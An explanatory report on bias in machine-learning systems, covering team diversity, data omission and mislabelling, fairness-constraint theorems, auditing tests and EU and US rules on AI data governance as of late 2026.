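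The pairs discussed each feature and scored it from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). Afterwards the students filled in anonymous forms about themselves, and the researchers compared the 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member to the other 14. In this table, the figures for fair features rejected and risky features given top priority are derived from the other figures, which the researchers report.

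| Average per pair, out of eight features | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Risky features given top priority | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features rejected | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The researchers' main measure is the number of risky features a pair rejected plus the number of fair features it gave top priority. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs averaged 6.92 out of 16, and the other pairs averaged 6.50. On average, the diverse pairs rejected nearly one more risky feature but gave top priority to about 0.5 fewer fair features.

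The LGBTQ-diverse pairs were also no less likely to give a risky feature top priority, but they rejected outright some features that other pairs gave a middling score. Magalhães and colleagues report that the LGBTQ-diverse pairs made slightly fewer clear mistakes, 2.15 against 2.29, but the figures in the table work out to 2.23 and 2.21, so even that small advantage may come from a counting error.

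Magalhães and colleagues did not test whether differences this small could be due to chance, because they thought the sample was too small. They also waited until after the task to decide which pairs counted as diverse. The form asked about six characteristics, including sex, race and disability, and the researchers chose sexual orientation because it split the pairs into two groups of similar size. That is a sensible practical reason, and they did not want to make students disclose their orientation in advance. But the choice classified some pairs oddly, since two gay men would count as diverse while a straight Black woman and a straight white man would not.

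The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of LGBTQ students' own opinions. People with reason to fear discrimination may plausibly reject a discriminatory feature more firmly, and a larger experiment could test this. This experiment does not show that team diversity promotes software fairness, which is what the paper's title claims.

### What developers say about mixed teams

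The interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues at a software company give examples of how a mixed team might notice more. One interviewee said that having a deaf colleague made the team rethink how people would use its system, when it might otherwise have treated accessibility as a side issue. Another team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, and other visible conditions that standard models had failed to represent.

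These accounts of design changes are specific and deserve some weight. But the interviewees were not anonymous, some took part because colleagues had recommended them, and the questions were about reducing bias, which few people would want to seem to oppose. None of them reported any conflict over diversity. De Souza Santos and colleagues find this surprising because other research has found communication problems and tension in diverse teams. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 were white and only one was Black, so much of what they said about racial diversity was about hypothetical colleagues.

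### Hiring different people

A company that wants a more diverse team can recruit more widely, but it has to decide what it means by "diverse". Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish several meanings. A team may have equal numbers from each group, match each group's share of the population, or deliberately include more people from long-excluded groups.

A company whose developers match the population can still have many teams with nobody from a small group. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the population and exactly 4% of the company's developers. If the company randomly assigns developers to teams of five, the chance that a team has nobody from the group is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. A company that wants the group's knowledge in a particular project has to deliberately assign somebody from the group to it.

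Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think fairness can require giving some groups more than proportional representation in certain decisions. Their example is a public discussion about whether American courts should use software that predicts reoffending. They think Black, Latino and Indigenous communities should have more than a proportional share of the seats because the justice system has harmed them disproportionately. An employer that applied the same principle to hiring could face legal limits on diversity programmes.

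The jobs that recruits are given matter as well as the number hired. In a survey reported in *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023), 44% of respondents thought diversifying datasets was the most important remedy. Others wanted more diverse teams, and one wanted more Black developers "in leadership roles where the decisions are made". The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues partly supports both opinions. Better data reduced bias, and hiring different engineers would probably have changed little if they had no say over the data or the goal.

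New recruits could also improve labelling. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that hateful terms in Spanish vary from country to country, so annotators who know the local dialect should recognise more of them. Members of the groups that the abuse targets may also notice insults that others miss. Employing them for this reason would burden them, however, because they would spend their working days reading abuse of people like themselves.

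A separate argument for fair recruitment is that qualified people should have an equal chance of a well-paid job whether or not they make the software fairer. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object to treating better performance as the reason for diversity, because this makes people from excluded groups justify their presence, which nobody asks of the majority.

### Reviewing each other's work

If a company cannot change a team quickly, it can ask people outside the team to review its decisions. A mixed group of reviewers could question the choice of label, the groups in the test set and the threshold. The engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues controlled none of these. An interviewee in the study by de Souza Santos and colleagues warned that even a structured ethics review can become superficial if everyone in it has a similar background.

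Review also takes time. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that critical discussion makes groups more reliable partly by delaying agreement, which can conflict with a company's wish for speed. A review that has never delayed a product is probably not achieving much. Diversity, particularly of gender, has also sometimes increased tension in software teams without improving their performance, according to research cited by De Souza Santos and colleagues. They recommend stable teams and training for leaders, but did not test either in their interviews.

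The case for mixed review rests mainly on such accounts and on the general argument that people who think differently make different mistakes. Cowgill and colleagues' finding about correlated errors supports that argument, but the researchers combined the programs mathematically, and no engineer reviewed another's work.

### Reminders, training and checklists

Reminding developers about bias costs almost nothing. In the experiment, the reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic. Suppose a program rates women 10 points too low on average, and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. Its mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, is 10² + 20², or 500. If a reminder makes the developer more careful and reduces the standard deviation to 15, the mean squared error falls to 10² + 15², or 325, but the program still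 rates women 10 points too low on average.

The technical guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it. But most of the engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and as a group they produced worse programs than those who received only the reminder. The guide's benefit is also hard to interpret because, although the researchers assigned it at random, the engineers who understood it may have been more skilled or careful to begin with.

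A half-understood technique can thus be worse than none, which is a problem for the many tools now available. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) lists 62 publicly available ones and warns that developers may lack the expertise to use them well. A company would do better to teach its staff one method properly and check their work than to give them a guide to several.

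There is less reason to use courses that try to change automatic associations. Engineers whose test scores showed weaker associations between gender and careers did not write less biased programs, so a course that lowered everyone's score might not make their software less biased.

Other researchers have tried to make bias seem more real to developers. *Behavior Matters* (2024) proposes an add-on for the software that data scientists write code in. Someone building a model to approve loans would see a true story about the harm such a model can do, followed by a hint about treating vulnerable groups fairly. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also uses memorable stories to reach developers who think responsible AI is irrelevant to their work. A vivid story may motivate people more than a plain reminder, but motivation was probably not the main obstacle in the experiment by Cowgill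 and colleagues. The researchers planned to grade the students on their accuracy for a representative group, so the students already stood to lose marks by underrating women.

Stories could work better when people are choosing what to build. The exercise with the bank's features was modelled on a 2025 experiment by Ayoola and others, cited by Magalhães and colleagues. Ayoola and others reported that personas (descriptions of imaginary users) encouraged developers to give antisocial features a lower priority. A company can give personas to an existing team, though somebody still has to think of the right ones.

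Checklists are easier for developers to follow than technical guides. A developer can report a model's errors for each group without sharing that group's experience or knowing how to correct a skewed sample, and a manager can easily check whether the figures have been reported. But a general list will leave out anything its writers did not foresee. Few writers would have thought to tell the Toronto school boards to check what happened to pupils whose surnames began with Z. Somebody has to adapt the list to each project, and research cited in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) treats this as a job in itself.

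### Consulting the people affected

Developers can also ask the people whom a system will affect. They may know things that even a mixed team does not, especially about whether the system is a good idea. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe two uses for software that predicts who will fail to repay a loan. One lender could use the predictions to offer borrowers academic support before they got into difficulty, while another could use them to decide whom to shame in public replies on social media. Both programs could be equally accurate for every group, so a test of the model would not reveal the difference, but borrowers would notice it immediately.

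People who do the work can also say which parts of it a prediction cannot replace. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of software that advises students on courses. Experienced counsellors know that students also need encouragement and someone to talk to when they are anxious, which may matter most to those who are the first in their family to go to university. A team of engineers might overlook this and treat the whole job as a prediction problem.

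The usual criticism of consultation is that it can be token. A company may invite a few people to a meeting after it has chosen the label, bought the data and promised a delivery date, when they can change hardly anything. Such a meeting can even do harm, by winning trust for a system it hasn't improved. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that involving a community that distrusts the government may make its members trust an algorithm more, whether or not the algorithm deserves it.

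The timing of a consultation and the authority it gives people are therefore better signs that it is serious than the number who attend. The people consulted should be able to reject the label or the whole project, and the company should be able to name a decision it changed because of them. Employing somebody from the affected group can achieve this more reliably than meetings. A staff member interviewed by de Souza Santos and colleagues said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked".

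Fazelpour and De-Arteaga called in 2021 for more research on how diversity affects the choice of a problem. Neither experiment tests this, because the engineers could not choose what to predict and the students could only rank features the researchers had written.

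## Whether the remedy for one route works on another

The two engineers in Suresh and Guttag's story tried to fix different faults by adding more data on women. The extra pictures improved the smile detector, but the extra files, which had the same biased ratings, did not improve the hiring model.

Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by treating a dataset as the result of two steps. A sampling function, *s*, picks some people from the population. Measuring functions, *r* for features and *t* for labels, then turn those people's real qualities into records. The smile detector's fault lay in *s*, so picking different people repaired it. The same remedy would not repair the hiring model, because its fault lay in *t*, which also labels every new file. Better labels would not have helped the smile detector, whose labels were presumably right already.

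This is the best argument for giving each route its own remedy, but Suresh and Guttag's 2021 version of the framework complicates it. That version replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack detector, which misses too many women's heart attacks until a researcher adds more women's records. But Suresh and Guttag point out that diagnoses can be less accurate for some groups. If doctors miss heart attacks more often in women than in men, the added records will contain the same missed diagnoses, and the detector will improve only on the cases that doctors recognise.

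The 2021 version also allows a remedy for one route to work on another. A developer can deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the data no longer reflect an unjust world. This changes *s* to compensate for a fault that *s* did not cause, much as reweighing does.

### Two ways to spoil the same data

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when one remedy can correct two different faults. Suppose a majority and a minority are equally likely to be good at a job, and the best possible rule based on the recorded features accepts half of each group. Of every 100 people the rule accepts, 70 are good at the job, compared with 30 of every 100 it rejects.

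Suppose the minority's data omits some good workers. Only 40% of them stay in the data, perhaps because the others found jobs elsewhere. Among the 100 people the best rule would accept, that leaves 28 good workers and all 30 bad ones. The data could instead be mislabelled, with everybody still included but prejudiced managers recording 30% of the good workers as bad. The same 100 people then appear as 49 good and 51 bad.

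Either way, bad records narrowly outnumber good ones even among the minority's strongest applicants. A model that can tell the groups apart will therefore make the fewest errors on these data by rejecting the whole minority. Ten times as much data from the same process would give 280 good records against 300 bad, or 490 against 510, and the model would still reject every minority applicant.

Omission is a form of reporting bias, but collecting more data in the same way does not fix it. If good and bad workers had gone missing at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 70 to 30, and a model with enough data would have learned the right rule. The company has to find the missing workers. The skewed samples in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues had a similar fault, because they contained too few high-scoring women.

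Blum and Stangl's main remedy fits the model under a fairness constraint without changing the data. The developer has only the biased data to check the constraint against. If the best rule violates the constraint on those data, the constraint excludes that rule and the remedy cannot work. The table shows the best rule applied to 200 people from each group.

| | Majority | Minority after omission | Minority after mislabelling |
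|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, recorded as good | 70 | 28 | 49 |
| Accepted, recorded as bad | 30 | 30 | 51 |
| Rejected, recorded as good | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Rejected, recorded as bad | 70 | 70 | 79 |
| Share of the recorded good accepted | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the recorded bad accepted | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Share of everyone accepted | 50% | 41% | 50% |

After omission, the best rule satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates match the majority's. It fails demographic parity, because many of the people it would have accepted are missing from the data. After mislabelling, the best rule satisfies demographic parity, because nobody is missing from the data, but it fails equalized odds, because some of the people recorded as bad are really good.

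Omission and mislabelling do not change the result of an equal opportunity test, even if they happen together. The test counts only people recorded as good, and each fault removes accepted and rejected good people from that category at the same rate, so the share accepted stays at 70%.

The constraint must also stop the model from rejecting the whole minority. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects every good minority applicant has to reject every good majority applicant too. For each 100 strong applicants in the majority, that costs 40 extra errors, because the model loses 70 good workers and avoids only 30 bad ones. In the minority it saves two errors. If *m* is the minority's share of the population, the best rule wins as long as

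40 × (1 − *m*) > 2 × *m*

which is true unless the minority makes up more than about 95% of the population. A second condition, which stops the model from accepting everyone, also holds here. Blum and Stangl prove that if the minority is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, equal opportunity recovers the rule from any amount of omission or mislabelling short of the total.

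They also tried reweighing, which gives the minority's good records extra weight until the two groups have the same proportion of good records. After omission the weight is 2.5, which turns 28 good records against 30 bad back into 70 against 30. After mislabelling it is about 1.86, which turns 49 against 51 into 91 against 51. The best rule scores highest in both cases.

When both faults occur together, however, reweighing can fail because their effects on the share of people labelled good can cancel out. Suppose that a quarter of each group is good and the features identify them perfectly. A minority of 240 people then has 60 good members and 180 bad ones. If two thirds of the bad are missing from the data and managers mislabel half of the good, the data contain 120 people, of whom 30 are labelled good. That is a quarter, the same share as in the majority, so reweighing changes nothing.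 But 30 of the 60 people who ought to be accepted are labelled bad, and with slightly more mislabelling the model would reject all 60.

Blum and Stangl's summary table matches these results for equal opportunity, equalized odds and reweighing. It leaves out demographic parity, which they call inadequate for both faults. They are right about omission, but their argument does not hold for mislabelling, which changes nobody's features and so cannot change how many people the best rule accepts. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived a condition under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. With mislabelling alone, this condition is the same as the one for equal opportunity.

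The routes don't always need separate remedies. At least in this model, a single constraint can correct both prejudiced labels and a selective gap in the data, and the developer doesn't need to know which is present.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The result depends on equal base rates. Suppose the best rule accepts half of the majority but only a quarter of the minority, and that in both groups, as before, 70% of the people it accepts and 30% of those it rejects are good. Of 200 people in the minority, it accepts 50, of whom 35 are good, and rejects 150, of whom 45 are good. It therefore accepts 35 of the 80 good people, or 44%, compared with 70% in the majority. This rule would violate equal opportunity even if the data were perfect.

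Blum and Stangl acknowledge that base rates are not always equal, but they cite evidence that different groups commit some offences at similar rates even though the police arrest one group much more often. Drug use in Oakland fits this pattern, according to Lum and Isaac's estimate. Base rates were not equal in the case of the American health-care score, because Black patients were sicker on average.

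The theorem also requires the mislabelling to be random among good workers, so it does not contradict the earlier point that a model can copy its managers' prejudice perfectly and still satisfy equal opportunity. A model can copy a prejudice only if some feature predicts whom it affects. If the managers had rejected all the women who had taken career breaks, a model could learn to do the same and would still satisfy equal opportunity as measured on the recorded labels. Real prejudice often follows such a pattern.

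How well the remedy works also depends on the amount of data, which Blum and Stangl assume is unlimited. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated omission in a minority that made up 20% of the population and applied equalized odds, which should work as well as equal opportunity against this fault. Their model had only seven numbers to fit. It agreed with the best rule on 83.7% of new cases when trained on 300 examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000.

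With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than a constrained one when at most 20% of the good minority examples were missing. A company with a few thousand files and a mild problem might therefore make its model worse by adding the constraint. When Akpinar and colleagues gave the groups different base rates, the constrained model no longer recovered the best rule even with 30,000 examples.

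Sharma and Deshpande relaxed some of the assumptions, showing, for example, that the best rule can be more reliable for some people than for others as long as its error rate stays below a fixed limit. They also considered bias that repeats, as when each year's model helps produce the next year's labels. Suppose the minority is 40% of the population and every round mislabels another 30% of the good workers still recorded as good. The 70 good workers become 49, then 34, then 24, then 17. According to the theorem's conditions, equal opportunity still recovers the best rule after three rounds but fails after the fourth. A constraint that works now may therefore stop working if nobody corrects the labeling process.

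### What balancing does to real data

Real datasets don't record the source of their bias, but experiments with balanced data give some idea of how far a remedy for scarcity can go. Such a remedy works best when the labels are fairly trustworthy and some groups are rare. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared models that classify people's sex from photographs, trained on three sets of faces. One set, BalancedFace, was designed to fill gaps in the others. Training on BalancedFace cut the largest difference between racial groups in the true positive rate, the measure that equal opportunity compares, by more than half but did not eliminate it. Overall accuracy fell modestly.

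Balancing achieved much less in a study of tissue samples. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) measured how well software could identify patients' sex, age group and race from microscope slides, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on demographically balanced data lowered the average score for race from 0.662 to 0.644, and for sex from 0.828 to 0.822. The clues to race were weak, but nearly all of them remained after balancing, so a diagnostic model trained on such slides could still use them as proxies even if its developers had balanced the patients.

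The number of examples was also a poor guide to each group's results. The software recognised White patients less well than Black patients, although White patients had more training cases. The largest age groups scored lower than the smaller groups of youngest and oldest patients. Balancing left the ranking of the racial groups largely unchanged. This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that a group's scarcity does not reliably predict whether balancing will help it.

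Removing a group from the data sometimes seems to make little difference. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effects of scarcity and biased labels separately. In one test, a simple model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases) was 0.77 with all the minority's data and 0.76 with none. The minority probably resembled the majority closely enough for the model to learn from the majority's records. But an overall score can hide a larger loss for a small group, so this result alone would not justify leaving the group out.

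A remedy applied to the model may not work until the data is balanced. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) trained one model to recognise patients' sex as well as classify their skin lesions, and used the extra task to influence what the model learned. When the data had equal numbers of men and women, the model learned to recognise sex reasonably well, and its sex bias fell. When the data was 5% women and 95% men, the model identified men confidently but failed to identify women, and its sex bias persisted.

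Developers sometimes force a model to represent all groups alike so that it cannot use race or sex. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show that this can obstruct attempts to reduce bias and even create new bias. They distinguish two versions. If the model's internal representations have the same distribution in every group, its predictions must satisfy demographic parity. If the distributions match only among people with the same label, the predictions must satisfy equalized odds.

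If a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, even a perfect model would violate demographic parity. Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray datasets, and concluded that making groups look alike is neither desirable in itself nor enough for fairness. They accept, however, that a model may use age or race as a misleading shortcut.

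Karvonen and Marks had good results when they edited out race and sex in models that judged résumés, but editing out age might not work as well in a medical model, because the likelihood of illness varies with age.

### The blurry picture of Obama

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared how a program that sharpens blurry photographs had turned a blurry but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the program had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, disagreed with him in the argument that followed.

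According to Suresh and Guttag, people objected that LeCun's statement treated data as a fixed object, cut off from the history and choices that produced it, though they did not necessarily think the statement was false. Stinson goes further and argues that algorithms can themselves be biased, so that correcting the dataset will not always be enough.

LeCun's example from Senegal supports Stinson's argument more than his own, because a program that made everyone look African would be as wrong about white people as the original was about Obama. The scarcity of Black faces determined which mistake the original made, but a program designed to return the likeliest kind of face would leave out the less likely kinds whichever group was scarce. Suppose 80% of the sharp faces consistent with a blurry picture are white. Such a program will return a white face every time, and will still do so if better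 data bring the share down to 60%. A program that showed several possible faces would at least reveal its uncertainty.

Stinson also separates the question of where in a system the bias lies from the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The usual division into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms confuses the two. The same criticism applies to the three routes, because data bias and reporting bias are faults in a dataset, while implicit bias concerns the people who made the decisions. Finding that a dataset has too few Black faces therefore does not rule out implicit bias, since people chose that dataset and decided it was good enough.

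Stinson attributes the narrow range of faces in computer vision datasets partly to the lack of diversity in computer science departments and partly to where researchers have the opportunity to work. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million pictures, is geographically skewed, with about 45% of its images from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising bridegrooms, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India. Collecting more pictures would help the model recognise bridegrooms, but if researchers in the same few countries keep choosing what to collect, the next dataset may well have a similar gap.

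One route can also lead to another. Hellström and colleagues use the term "inherited bias" for cases where one model's output becomes another model's input. Suppose a smile detector learns from too few older faces and often misses older people's smiles. If a company uses it to label customers as satisfied or dissatisfied, a model trained on those labels will learn that older customers are more often dissatisfied. Data on another million older customers would not fix this second model, because its problem is false labels rather than scarce data, and the same detector would label the new customers.

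This can happen with instruments as well as models. Stinson mentions blood oxygen monitors calibrated for lighter skin, which often fail to detect dangerously low oxygen in people with dark skin. A hospital's data could include plenty of dark-skinned patients and still contain misleading readings for them.

Discrimination can also make data scarce. If managers refuse to hire women, the company will have few supervisors' ratings of women, however many women applied. Even if it chooses a much better label, it will have too few examples to learn from. The company has to correct both the label and the shortage of examples, and correcting only one may help so little that the remedy looks useless.

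Some cases don't clearly belong to one of the three routes. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected and reported bumps in the road to help a city decide where to make repairs. People in richer areas were more likely to own smartphones, so poorer areas sent fewer reports. The missing reports are reporting bias, the unequal ownership reflects inequality in society, and the failure to foresee the problem may reflect who was on the team. But the city could begin to correct the problem without deciding which description is best. If 80% of people in one area have a smartphone and 40% in another, counting each report from the second area twice would be a sensible start.

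### Causes outside the three routes

A system can be unfair because of the goal its developers gave it, even if its data are complete and accurate and its developers come from every group. Stinson's example is a standard method for dividing people into clusters, which places the cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from people to their nearest centre.

Suppose a health service uses this method to choose sites for two clinics along a road. Fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and five members of a minority at kilometre 20. The method puts the clinics at 0 and 10.9 kilometres, so everyone in the majority lives within a kilometre of a clinic, but the minority has to travel about nine. This happens even though the data include every resident at the right address. Stinson cites researchers who altered the method so that a small, distant group gets a centre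 of its own. Here that would put the clinics at 5 and 20 kilometres. It is debatable whether a hundred people should travel five kilometres each so that five can have a clinic next door, and better data cannot settle the question because it is about the goal.

Other technical choices can hurt small groups. Suresh and Guttag call this learning bias. In research they cite, shrinking a model to save computing power made it less accurate on under-represented cases, because a model with limited capacity retains the information used for common ones. A privacy technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any individual had a similar effect. Better representation of these groups might reduce the harm, so a remedy for reporting bias could partly compensate for a design fault.

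Britain's replacement for its school-leaving exams in 2020 combined several faults. With the exams cancelled because of the pandemic, officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could not give the top grade, A*, to anyone at a school where no pupil had earned one before. Grades at state schools in poor areas fell on average, while those at private schools rose.

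Stinson blames the model, not the records, which included every school. That seems right about the ceiling on individual grades. But the records also reflect generations of unequal schooling, so a less restrictive model would probably still have disadvantaged the same pupils, though less.

Pooling unlike groups is another cause. In the earlier example, employment gaps meant different things in two groups, and giving the groups equal weight did not solve the problem. A real example from medicine is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. One model for everybody might suit no group particularly well, even if all were equally represented.

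Employing people with relevant experience is usually a remedy for implicit bias, but it can sometimes help with this problem too. In a study of Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some phrases that looked like threats turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. These interpretations corrected labels and showed where a general model would go wrong.

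A good model can also do harm if people use it for a purpose it wasn't built for. Courts have used tools built to estimate the risk of reoffending to help decide sentence lengths. Testing the predictions would not reveal the problem, because the new use doesn't change the model's accuracy.

These cases should not all count as implicit bias, even though people made every decision involved. A team drawn from every group could also choose to minimise the total distance, or sell a tool to a court that misuses it. If implicit bias included every bad decision, it would no longer explain why the make-up of the team matters.

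### Tests for an auditor

Suresh and Guttag provide no checklist of remedies because they don't want to imply that a complete set exists. They do suggest where to look for problems, which an auditor can then test for. Image datasets from the web often leave out groups or places. Labels that record human decisions, such as ratings and diagnoses, may be biased. Medical models are at particular risk from pooling different groups, and tools that advise people are at risk of misuse.

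| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of people in the data with outside figures | The group is smaller than it should be | Scarcity or omission |
| Reassess a random sample of the group's unfavourable labels | Many are wrong | Biased labels |
| Train on larger and larger samples | The group's error keeps falling | Scarcity |
| Let the model treat features differently in each group | The group's error falls without new data | Pooling |
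| Keep the data and change the goal or size of the model | The gap between groups changes | Model design |
| Compare the model's advice with people's final decisions | The gap appears only in the decisions | Use after release |

Reassessing labels is a powerful test, even with a small sample. In Blum and Stangl's model, all the minority members recorded as bad after omission are bad, but after 30% mislabelling, 30 of the 130 recorded as bad are good. If an auditor reassesses 20 of those 130 at random, the chance of finding no mistakes is only about one in 200. The reassessment needs evidence that the original prejudice has not affected, such as a blood test or a trial period at work, because asking the same managers to look again would prove little.

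This test should come before the learning curve, because a curve measured against bad labels can mislead. After mislabelling, a model that rejects the whole minority appears to have a 35% error rate on that group, when its true rate is 50%. The best rule appears to have a 36% error rate, when its true rate is 30%. An auditor who trusted the labels would therefore become more confident in the wrong model as more data came in.

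Remedies also need checking, because a model can seem to improve on biased data while its performance on the true outcomes hardly changes. This happened in one simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, which used a common technique for removing correlations with a protected attribute. Their software lets developers add a known fault to artificial data, apply a remedy and see whether it recovers the truth. This test is useful, but its result applies to a real system only if the developers have correctly guessed what is wrong with their data.

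None of the tests in the table can detect implicit bias directly. Cowgill and colleagues gave many engineers the same assignment. An ordinary company cannot afford to do that, but it could ask a few people from outside the team, including members of the affected groups, to choose a label, features and test groups before they see what the team chose. Where their choices differ, the company can train the model both ways and measure the effect on each group. A written record of who made each decision, and which alternatives they considered, would make this much easier.

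Sometimes a gap remains even when the labels prove correct on reassessment, the data include plenty of examples from the group, and changing the model makes no difference. It may be that the features are less informative about that group, in which case the company needs to record something new. Or the data may accurately describe the results of an injustice, as they would if an employer had given its minority staff less training. To recognise that, an auditor has to know the history of the workplace, and should start by asking the people who worked there.

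## What the law requires on each route

Whether a company has to look for any of these causes depends on where it operates. The European Union regulates how developers of risky systems handle their data, while the United States mostly leaves people to sue over the results. Neither requires a company to employ developers from the groups its software affects, and American law limits what a company may do to recruit them. Several of the rules changed in 2025 and 2026, and the table shows them as of early December 2026.

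| Route | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data bias | A duty to examine data for bias and reduce it, from December 2027 for hiring software | Liability for unjustified unequal effects, which individuals can enforce but federal agencies have orders not to |
| Reporting bias | A duty to use sufficiently representative data, from the same date | The same liability for effects, but no general duty about the data |
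| Implicit bias | Voluntary codes that encourage diverse teams | No duty, and a ban in most circumstances on choosing staff by race or sex |

### Europe's duties on data

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and some medical software, according to *Data and its governance in the European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, a Spanish government summary. A company that built a tool to score its own applicants would count as a "provider" under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Foreign providers have the same duties if people use their systems' output in the EU.

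Article 10 governs data, and its second paragraph deals with data bias. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures against any they find. This applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loop in predictive policing.

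Providers must also consider what their data are supposed to measure. If this rule had covered the American health-care score, its maker would have had to state what it was using cost to measure, and a reviewer might have asked whether cost was a good measure of illness.

The third paragraph deals with reporting bias. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

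It is unclear how much data on a minority the Act requires. As an earlier example showed, a model can make far more errors on a minority even when the data match the population exactly. The Act's phrase about statistical properties could support a demand for more minority files, but the Act does not say how many or set a maximum error gap. The technical standards that should give more detail are late.

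None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date for hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 without changing the content of the duties. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up national authorities.

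Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. The company would have a reason not to correct a bias in the tool, because the tool would lose its exemption if regulators considered the redesign significant.

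Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delayed its requirements. Supporters of those requirements, by contrast, complain that job applicants must wait another sixteen months for them. EU equality law still bans direct and indirect discrimination in employment, whether or not an employer uses software, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can't yet rely on the provider having checked for it.

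### Permission to use sensitive data

A developer usually has to know which people belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether a model is unfair to them. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act therefore paired the duty to examine data with a new permission to process such data, which van Bekkum (2024) analysed when it was still paragraph 5 of Article 10.

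The 2026 regulation moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for the duties that take effect in 2027. A provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, keep other parties from seeing them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a also extends the permission, on the same conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, though they do not have to test for bias.

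The Commission had proposed a looser test, requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict test, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored it. A strict test makes it harder for a company to collect data on people's ethnicity or medical history on the pretext of fairness. But a company that isn't sure it meets the test may decide not to measure bias.

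The conditions are easier to meet for some remedies than for others. A company needs sensitive data only for a limited time to test or retrain a model. But if it applied separate thresholds to ethnic groups, it would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. The ban on access by other parties could also obstruct outside audits. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the bias in the health-care score without knowing which patients were Black.

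### Diverse teams by voluntary code

*Article 95* of the Act covers voluntary codes of conduct for companies. One suggested aim is inclusive design, through "inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of stakeholders. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also mentions gender balance. Companies are not required to do any of this. The 2026 regulation changed only the article's paragraph about the needs of smaller companies.

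The Act has a binding rule about what staff know, but it is weak. Companies must support the "AI literacy" of people who operate and use AI systems for them, taking into account the groups the systems will affect. Since July 2026, they have no longer had to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. The rule is also aimed at people who run a system, not specifically at those who chose its label.

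There is little evidence that diverse teams build fairer systems, so a binding quota would have been hard to justify. A duty to consult affected people before choosing the label would have been more modest and easier to check, but Article 95 makes consultation voluntary too.

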